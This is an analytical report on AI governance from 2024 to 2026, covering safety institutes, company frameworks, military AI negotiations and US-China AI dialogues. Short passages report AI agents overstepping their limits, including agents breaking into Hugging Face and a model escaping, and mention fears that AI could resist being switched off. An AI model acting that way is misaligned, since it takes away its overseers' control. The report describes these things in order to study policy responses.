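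The American institute changed more. Its founding director resigned soon after Trump took office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though it kept many of its functions. Its new tasks included looking for security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. A state institute is still testing models, but the result measures the American lead as well as what a model might do to people, which suits a government whose president fears losing that lead.

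In China, a small group of well-connected experts argued for an AI safety institute. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, had warned a Shanghai conference that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. The group also included Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They are the kind of trusted insiders that localisation requires in Acharya's theory. In July 2024 the Party's leaders adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the official institute, and some claimed the title on websites they set up.

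CnAISDA links eight existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the Chinese government avoided having to choose one of them. When Singer and colleagues examined it in 2025, it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. They concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. The word order in its name also depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Canada, France and India had already built their institutes as networks, so this structure owes less to Chinese tradition than it might seem.

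The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) kept the foreign institutes' talk of catastrophic risk, which France and India played down, but did not take on their central task of testing models. Some of its members do test models, and this work has grown. At a meeting that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai in July 2026, Yao presented his team's progress on automated evaluation of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating safety. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, still calls the association a platform for dialogue.

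Other Chinese testing has less to do with catastrophe. The 2026 programme of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another member, includes smartphones and tools for writing software. In May 2026 China's computer emergency response team announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing, guided by several ministries and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative*, 2026). A state body with these powers could eventually do what the British institute does. So far, though, the best-known delay Chinese authorities have imposed on AI products is still the 2023 delay of the chatbots.

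AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls CnAISDA "potentially a kernel of important things to come". Singer and colleagues think the experts' concern is genuine, but that the Party backed them largely to gain a place in international discussions. Taking part may change the Party's motives, as it seems to have done in arms control, though that took well over a decade.

### Published company frameworks

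In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability that a future model might have, such as guiding an amateur through the production of a pathogen. It chooses tests for that ability, sets a threshold, and promises what it will do if a model crosses it, such as guarding the model more closely against theft or postponing release. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

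Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, had joined by the Paris summit. By the end of 2025 about a dozen developers had published frameworks, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but Zhipu had not.

In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, wrote its own version of the Seoul commitments. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that 17 companies endorsed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, none of which had signed at Seoul. The alliance's version kept safety teams, adversarial testing and openness about models, and left out the promise to set thresholds and stop at them. More Chinese companies therefore accepted a norm about testing, but they did not have to say in advance which results would make them hold a model back.

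In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with yellow lines that serve as early warnings and red lines that no model should cross. The laboratory has since tested models against it. Both organisations are respected in China, so they may persuade companies that would ignore a foreign text. But the laboratory cannot stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing a model.

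Some American companies did change their behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons. In 2026 it withheld Mythos from the public. These choices cost money, so they are better evidence of changed behaviour than a signature. Companies have also written exceptions into their own rules. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company could use such a clause whether it expects the careless rival to be Chinese or American.

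Chinese companies have become somewhat more open. In September 2025 DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* and compared the model with one from OpenAI. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model in 2026 and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to hijack or trick into breaking its rules than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested.

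CAISI's tests can't show whether Z.ai's better results come from its Seoul signature or its worse ones from insincerity, because the companies also differ in money, staff and technical choices. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American models. The most serious problem it identifies exists whether or not Z.ai is sincere. The company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who runs a private copy can get around the safeguards.

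Fu Ying defended open models when she announced CnAISDA in Paris. She accepted that they might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find faults. This argument suits China, whose companies release many of the best open models. The second version of TC260's framework, issued seven months later, was more cautious about them and warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. It proposed a stronger assessment of inherited flaws, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

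The promise made at the Seoul summit has become stricter in some places. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework and share it with regulators. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish one. Legislators added penalties to what had been a voluntary norm, the reverse of what happened to the summit texts. It helped that several companies were already publishing frameworks, so they could not easily argue that doing so was impossible.

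### Borrowing from the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI by the harm it could do. It bans a few uses, such as manipulative systems that cause serious harm, and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, but the act adds no new duties for most other software. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, which are heavier for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

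South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar structure to the EU's AI Act. Legislators kept a special category for uses that can seriously affect people, such as hiring, loans and health care, and called these uses "high-impact". They also required companies to label AI-generated content. But they banned no uses, and the safety duties for the largest models begin at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A company that breaks the EU's high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

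South Korea's National Assembly combined 19 bills into its AI law, and the law's full title mentions the development of AI before the creation of trust. South Korea wants its own companies to compete with American and Chinese ones, so economic interest explains the small fines well enough. It is hard to judge whether companies have changed their conduct, because the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

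Brazil's Senate followed the EU more closely in the bill it passed in December 2024, keeping both the banned uses and the high-risk category. Senators added payments to writers and artists whose work companies use to train models, which suited Brazil's musicians and publishers. They also took social media recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list, which suited technology companies and politicians who feared censorship. Domestic pressure shaped both changes, and neither is strong evidence of Brazilian beliefs about conflict.

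China's case is harder to classify. The second version of TC260's framework introduced risk grades based on a model's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. Ten days later, the committee asked for volunteers to draft a formal standard. An expert quoted in China Daily said the framework aligned China with international norms and also offered a "China solution". Both claims may be true, but similar rules don't prove that China borrowed from abroad. Grading risks is an obvious way to regulate a technology with thousands of uses, and the Bletchley signatories had agreed that countries might each classify risks in their own way.

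The EU has moved to soften the model that other countries borrowed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying by more than a year the high-risk rules that were due to apply from August 2026. Officials in Seoul or Brasília who copied the European categories could not be sure how they would work in practice, because European companies had not yet had to follow them.

### Whether adaptation spreads safety practice

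Singer and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from China's new institute and company commitments. They argue that safety ideas spread more reliably when people in each country rebuild them to suit national interests than when governments negotiate a rigid international system. The successive versions of TC260's framework support this argument. Although no treaty required the changes, the second version added a detailed treatment of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, put human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI, and suggested emergency "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

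Sheehan and Singer also give a reason to think the framework was more than diplomacy. Officials released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, where they presented a different initiative. Only four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan for standards to implement it, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within about a year. Even so, Sheehan and Singer expect content control to remain the main concern of China's binding rules.

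On a pessimistic reading, governments keep the vocabulary of safety while removing whatever would restrain them. The summit texts closely fit this reading, except that by 2026 they had dropped the vocabulary too. The Chinese company commitments also fit it, because they lack a threshold. Singer and colleagues partly concede the point when they say that safety ideas can cross borders if they complement national interests. But a safety norm is most useful when it conflicts with an interest, such as a company's wish to release a profitable model before its rivals.

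Companies could all describe themselves as committed to trustworthy AI and still differ in what they have agreed to do. Suppose a company discovers before launch that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and its engineers don't know how to prevent this. If the company signed the Seoul commitments and set a threshold for this ability, it has promised not to release the model. If it signed only the Chinese version, it has promised to test for such dangers but can decide what to do about them. A company in a country that merely endorsed the New Delhi declaration need not have tested for them.

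The optimists have the better case about testing, which has spread to several countries and survived changes of name and government. Their case is weaker than the pessimists' on promises to hold back a dangerous model, because even the company with the strictest promise can rewrite its framework before the launch. In a place like California, the law would at least require the company to publish the new version and explain the change.

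## How states rewrote the rules proposed for military AI

Governments would give up more under rules on military AI than under civilian safety norms, because an effective rule would take a weapon or a tactic away from their armed forces. Since 2014 they have discussed weapons that choose their own targets, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Nearly all say people must stay in control of such weapons, but several have defined that control, or the weapons to be banned, so that their own armed forces would give up nothing.

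### Three formulas for human control

Suppose a commander releases twenty armed drones over ten kilometres of road. For the next six hours, they will attack anything their software identifies as a tank. In the fourth hour, refugees come down the road on tractors, and the software mistakes the tractors for tanks.

Campaigners want "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 proposed in 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition, but most versions require users to understand how the weapon will behave, to limit where, when and against what it operates, and to be able to intervene. On a strict reading, the commander has to approve each strike, while a looser one could let the drones attack by themselves, but only over a shorter stretch of road, for less time, and with someone watching who could call them back.

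The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that nobody has to control the weapon by hand. The commander could therefore exercise all his judgement before launch, by checking test results and intelligence about who uses the road. If he did so carefully, he complied with the directive even though nobody was watching when the tractors arrived. He would have violated it if he had known that refugees used the road every day.

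"Responsible use", the phrase in the name of the REAIM summits on military AI, is even looser. It mainly concerns the institution behind the attack, which should review the weapon's legality, test the software, train the operators and keep a clear chain of command. An army that did all this could release the drones under any conditions its own lawyers accepted.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which drafts texts for the CCW, combined the rival terms into "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets each side emphasise the word it prefers. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines the weapon more precisely, as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The commander's drones plainly meet that definition. The *Rolling text* also warns that no part of the draft has consensus until the whole does,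 so any government could reopen any phrase until the last day.

The American formula fits the faith in technology that scholars attribute to American strategic culture, because it allows a well-tested machine to carry out a decision made hours earlier. It also suits any army that expects to have more drones than people to supervise them.

### China's five criteria

In a 2018 working paper, China gave a five-part description of the weapons it would prohibit. In 2022 it used much the same description for "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it distinguished from acceptable ones.

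| Criterion | What it means | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Jammers and unarmed scouts, even if they guide a strike |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task | A drone that an operator supervises for part of its flight |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Anything with a working recall signal |
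| Indiscriminate effect | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets | Anything programmed to attack only tanks or radars |
| Evolution | The weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | Anything whose software stays the same after launch |

The 2022 paper lists these as characteristics that unacceptable weapons should include, and adds that the list may be incomplete. The natural reading is that a weapon is banned only if it has all five. The commander's drones fall outside the ban because they attack only what they identify as tanks and do not learn on the way. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that China bought in the 1990s, also falls outside it. The Harpy circles until it detects a radar, then dives on it without human approval. The automatic guns that defend warships against missiles are not banned either, because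 sailors can switch them off.

China's description of an acceptable weapon is more demanding. People must be able to suspend the weapon at any time, and it must comply with the law of war. Many weapons are therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable. For example, a drone that nobody can recall once jamming cuts its radio link is not clearly acceptable, but it isn't unacceptable if it attacks only radars.

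China's proposed ban covers only weapons that kill indiscriminately, change their own behaviour and cannot be stopped. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, since it might attack its owners. China would therefore give up almost nothing under the ban, while still siding with the many states that want one. In 2018 Chinese diplomats said they wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

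China's internet regulator and its standards committee worry that civilian AI could learn unexpected abilities and resist being switched off, and the same fear may have shaped the definition. But if fear had been the Chinese diplomats' main motive, they would presumably have made either characteristic enough for a ban. Instead they required all five, which exempts nearly every weapon China might build. A country that believes it is catching up has good reason to do this, whatever its strategic culture.

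### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and revised it that November. Its measures include legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of the most consequential uses, training, testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not ban any weapon. American officials removed the first version's sentence calling for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

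The summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, produced three similar texts, none of them legally binding.

| Text | On human control | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Use within a responsible human chain of command; staff take "appropriate care" | Nearly 60 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Safeguards and human oversight | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
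| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Human judgement and control over force; human control of nuclear decisions | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility for weapons; clear chains of command | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

The texts became more detailed but not steadily stronger. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 20 principles in the A Coruña text, including risk assessments and robust testing. Governments also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, though only "where consistent with national security". RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, reports that governments left out three of the five main recommendations from the summits' own expert commission: a binding agreement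 on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

On the day the A Coruña summit ended, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text. A later list, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 countries, still well short of the Seoul summit's total. It includes Britain, France, Pakistan, South Korea and Ukraine, but not India or Israel. Five EU members are also missing: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Fear of Russia does not seem enough to explain their absence, because although all but Slovakia border Russia, so do Finland, Norway and Ukraine, which endorsed the text. Brazil and Mexico are missing too, though both want a treaty, so absence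 does not always mean that a country dislikes limits.

The available explanations for the American absence are second-hand. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, and RSIS mentions the fear that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want restrictions but fear being the only ones to follow them. These pressures may all have played a part, but the simplest explanation for Washington's absence is the change of government, since it endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts under Biden and refused a similar one under Trump.

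China endorsed the first text but neither of the later ones, though Xi was leader throughout. The nuclear sentence in the Seoul text was probably not the obstacle, since Xi accepted the same principle in talks with Biden two months later. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces a summary of the Chinese delegate Li Chijiang's remarks in A Coruña. He wanted weapons to remain under human control at all times, asked countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", and favoured writing rules at the UN.

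Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, gave a fuller but unofficial explanation. He wrote that China found "responsible use" too vague, feared that the text would entrench Western dominance, and needed room to develop its own systems. The first complaint is hard to reconcile with the other two, because a vague and voluntary text could hardly hold China back. Jin attributed the American refusal to a wish to keep the US lead and write rules only with allies, but he cited no American official. Trump and Xi have made their own statement on military AI, so neither power has refused to discuss the subject altogether.

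### Whether existing law is enough

American and Russian officials both argue that autonomous weapons need no new treaty because existing law covers them. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. These duties fall on the people who use a weapon, whatever the weapon is. For example, a commander who sends drones down a road he knows is full of refugees already violates this law.

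American officials add that autonomy could make attacks more accurate, so a ban might lead to more civilian deaths, and that rules written too early may forbid the wrong things. Russian officials object to "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no agreed legal content, and want each state to decide how to keep control. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles included prohibitions based on existing law. For example, they would have banned inherently indiscriminate weapons, which are already illegal.

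The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees that the law applies, but doubts that users of these weapons can follow it. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it argues that they probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The law requires a commander to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The commander with the twenty drones can't do this, because by the fourth hour nobody is looking at the road. The UN human rights office is also concerned that machines may be unable to make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

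The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the rest. An American lawyer could rightly answer that a careful commander would send the drones for twenty minutes, over a road he had just checked, but existing law sets no time limit, and an army short of operators will be tempted to choose a long one. The main purpose of a new treaty would be to make armies adopt the same limits.

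If general law were enough, the CCW protocols on mines and blinding lasers would also have been unnecessary, because the law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering when governments added them in the 1990s. The United States and Russia joined both protocols, so they evidently accept that specific rules can be worth having. Military usefulness explains their different position on autonomous weapons better than legal principle does, because both countries expect to use these weapons, whereas neither depended on blinding lasers.

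### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group had a cautious mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty (UN, 2025). In March 2026, Belgium warned the group against a "consensus spree", in which governments would reach agreement by deleting paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). On 4 September, the last day of the talks, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that American and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement. The group nevertheless adopted a report by consensus that day, according to a UN transcript of its chair's later remarks to a preparatory meeting.

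Campaigners thought the report had been badly weakened. The ICRC was more positive about the draft it had seen. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) commended the group for elements that captured much of the discussion and reflected real areas of agreement.

The number of states that support going further depends on how support is defined. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaigning organisations, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. About 100 favour legally binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. Not all 163 necessarily support binding rules, since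 a government can vote for talks without wanting them to produce a treaty.

Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. The United States had supported the assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but that one mainly asked for a report.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled at once. Russia refused to approve the agenda unless the conference restricted when observers could speak. It wanted them to speak only at the end of the day, and it wanted their whole segment stopped if any state complained that they had been political. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia's main target was the EU, because the EU had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United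 States joined EU members in objecting to Russia's conditions. Governments held much of the week's discussion informally and in private.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate to negotiate. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. France sought a compromise with both binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

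The most detailed account of the drafting is by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports these versions:

| When | The task | The product | The content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 | Rules on autonomous weapons |
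| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" | Mainly existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Existing law, ways to apply it, and further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Still under discussion |
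| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | None specified |

News agencies confirm the main steps. AFP saw the draft with the "framework protocol", according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Reuters saw a draft that would "progressively develop further rules" without immediately considering binding ones. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told AFP that some countries had opposed the word "negotiate" and then accepted "elaborate", according to Jovem Pan's *Países abrem caminho para acordo global sobre a regulamentação de armas autônomas*. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story, also gives "elaborate" as the final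 verb. Løvold is the only source for Thursday's bracketed text, the 2:00 draft, and the claim that Russia had "prohibitions and restrictions" removed.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but his evidence about the last night is about Russia. He says Russia rejected the 2:00 draft, and he repeats hallway talk that its delegation lacked instructions to accept any negotiations. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. The American proposal shows what the United States wanted, but not whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 draft alone.

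The word "elaborate" matters less than campaigners feared. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. Losing the word "protocol" in Geneva matters more, because keeping it would have meant that the result had to be law. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter less, since Thöni said the talks would still work out which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

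The new mandate goes further than the old one because governments now have to write an instrument rather than just its elements. They have two years to do so. The expert group will also recommend the text's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The parties would then have to adopt the text by consensus. Nothing obliges them to ban a weapon, make the text binding or agree on anything by 2028.

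Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the result fell short of the treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026.

### The effects of fear and of the veto

In 2026 governments considered military AI under three decision rules, and comparing the outcomes helps separate what governments wanted from what the rules allowed. The General Assembly decides by majority, and it adopted a clear call for negotiations despite American and Russian opposition. At A Coruña each government could choose whether to sign, and the United States and China did not. In Geneva one objection could block a decision, so the majority kept weakening the text until Russia accepted it.

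The consensus rule therefore explains why the Geneva mandate is so weak, but not why Russia and the United States dislike binding limits. If the conference had voted, the seven countries' proposal would probably have passed, since Løvold reports that a clear majority backed it. The two powers could then have refused to sign the resulting treaty, as they did with the 1997 ban on landmines.

Because a single objection could block the 2:00 draft, other governments that disliked it did not need to say so once Russia had objected. Counting objections in Geneva would therefore understate the opposition. The October vote is better evidence because every government had to choose a position.

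Removing the veto would not by itself produce strong rules. No government could block the A Coruña text, yet its drafters left out the nuclear recommendation and qualified the promise to share information, presumably to attract signatures. Even so, the United States and China did not sign it.

It is harder to say how much of the opposition comes from threat perception. Russia's procedural tactics had little to do with AI. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia also obstructed a CCW meeting over observers in November 2024. The statements it wanted to stop were about Ukraine. Its objection to the word "negotiate" is better evidence, but Russia would have objected in the same way whether it feared Western cheating or simply valued its drones.

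American diplomats already preferred a non-binding text at the previous review conference in 2021, under Biden, according to EVZ's Romanian report *„Roboții ucigași” sunt la orizont*. Under Trump, the United States became less willing to sign even voluntary texts. Relative power predicts the lasting preference for non-binding texts just as well as culture does.

Opponents of the veto have two ways around it. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the treaty's 128 parties, or 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots had already counted 66 that were ready to negotiate, but they may not be willing to call a conference over Russian and American objections, and adopting a protocol there would probably still require consensus. Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

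The landmine treaty, which no government could veto, shows how much fear can affect arms agreements. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland kept to its binding ban for years. In 2025, citing the threat from Russia, they all decided to leave because they thought they might need mines. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and in February Finland was among the countries that endorsed responsible military AI in A Coruña.

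## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text, but their presidents have reached several understandings on AI with each other since 2024, none of them a treaty. Each government has published its own account of these understandings, and the two accounts have differed every time since May 2026.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | In only one account |
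|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Nothing of substance |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments on AI | US: the protocol and its target |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" | US: an agreement to use the new name |
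| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | People must be involved in military decisions (said on television) | AI should remain under human control | US: any limit on military use |
| Dialogue due on 27 November 2026 | No known result | No known result | – |

### From nuclear weapons to a dialogue

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The presidents achieved more when they met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this affirmation in their written accounts of the meeting, so critics can hold either government to it.

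The Lima understanding leaves open what AI may do before a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A president could still receive an AI warning of incoming missiles and have ten minutes to decide whether to believe it. Tsinghua University's CISS, where Xiao and Sun work, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines both can accept.

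Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue. Its spokesman talked about AI's development, its governance and the common welfare of the international community, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

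Bessent also said that there would probably be no talks if China were ahead, and that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A Chinese official who read these remarks had good reason to keep Beijing's own description of the talks vague.

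### The incident channel

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China Daily's report of the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and doesn't mention the proposal. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The officials who negotiate tariffs, rather than the two defence ministries, are therefore conducting the talks.

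By the end of that week, China had accepted the channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements by the White House and the Chinese State Council so similar that diplomats must have agreed on most of the wording beforehand. Both statements announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and the State Council "in November".

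Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear what the two sides would tell each other. The White House also did not say which agencies would run the channel, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned the risks of AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and of cyberattacks by non-state actors.

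The two governments could disagree even about those examples. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an American official could have seen an accident between two companies, to be handled domestically. A Chinese official might have wanted a warning within hours, in case the agents reached Chinese computers next. The United States may also want to complain about things that China doesn't recognise as incidents. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. China said the accusation was groundless, so it would be unlikely to welcome a call about it.

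The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to warn each other immediately if an accidental or unauthorised incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China have a channel for communicating about AI, but they have not agreed on when one must warn the other.

Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel needs named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks it can work without strategic trust, because both sides need only admit that they share some vulnerabilities. That is probably enough for one side to call the other, but less likely to be enough for it to believe the answer. The channel also works only if the other side answers, and in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

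Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out that companies have no part in the arrangement. This is a serious gap because a company will usually be the first to know that its model has escaped, and the US government can't warn China unless someone reports the escape to it. Trump has also limited what American officials can share. After the summit, he told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. American officials would have to describe a failure well enough for Chinese engineers to protect themselves, without explaining much about the model.

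### The November dialogue

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit group, that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. Bessent also expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The September sentences on AI don't mention testing. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), an account of a call between He and Bessent four days before Bessent's remarks, records China's complaints about American trade restrictions but doesn't mention AI.

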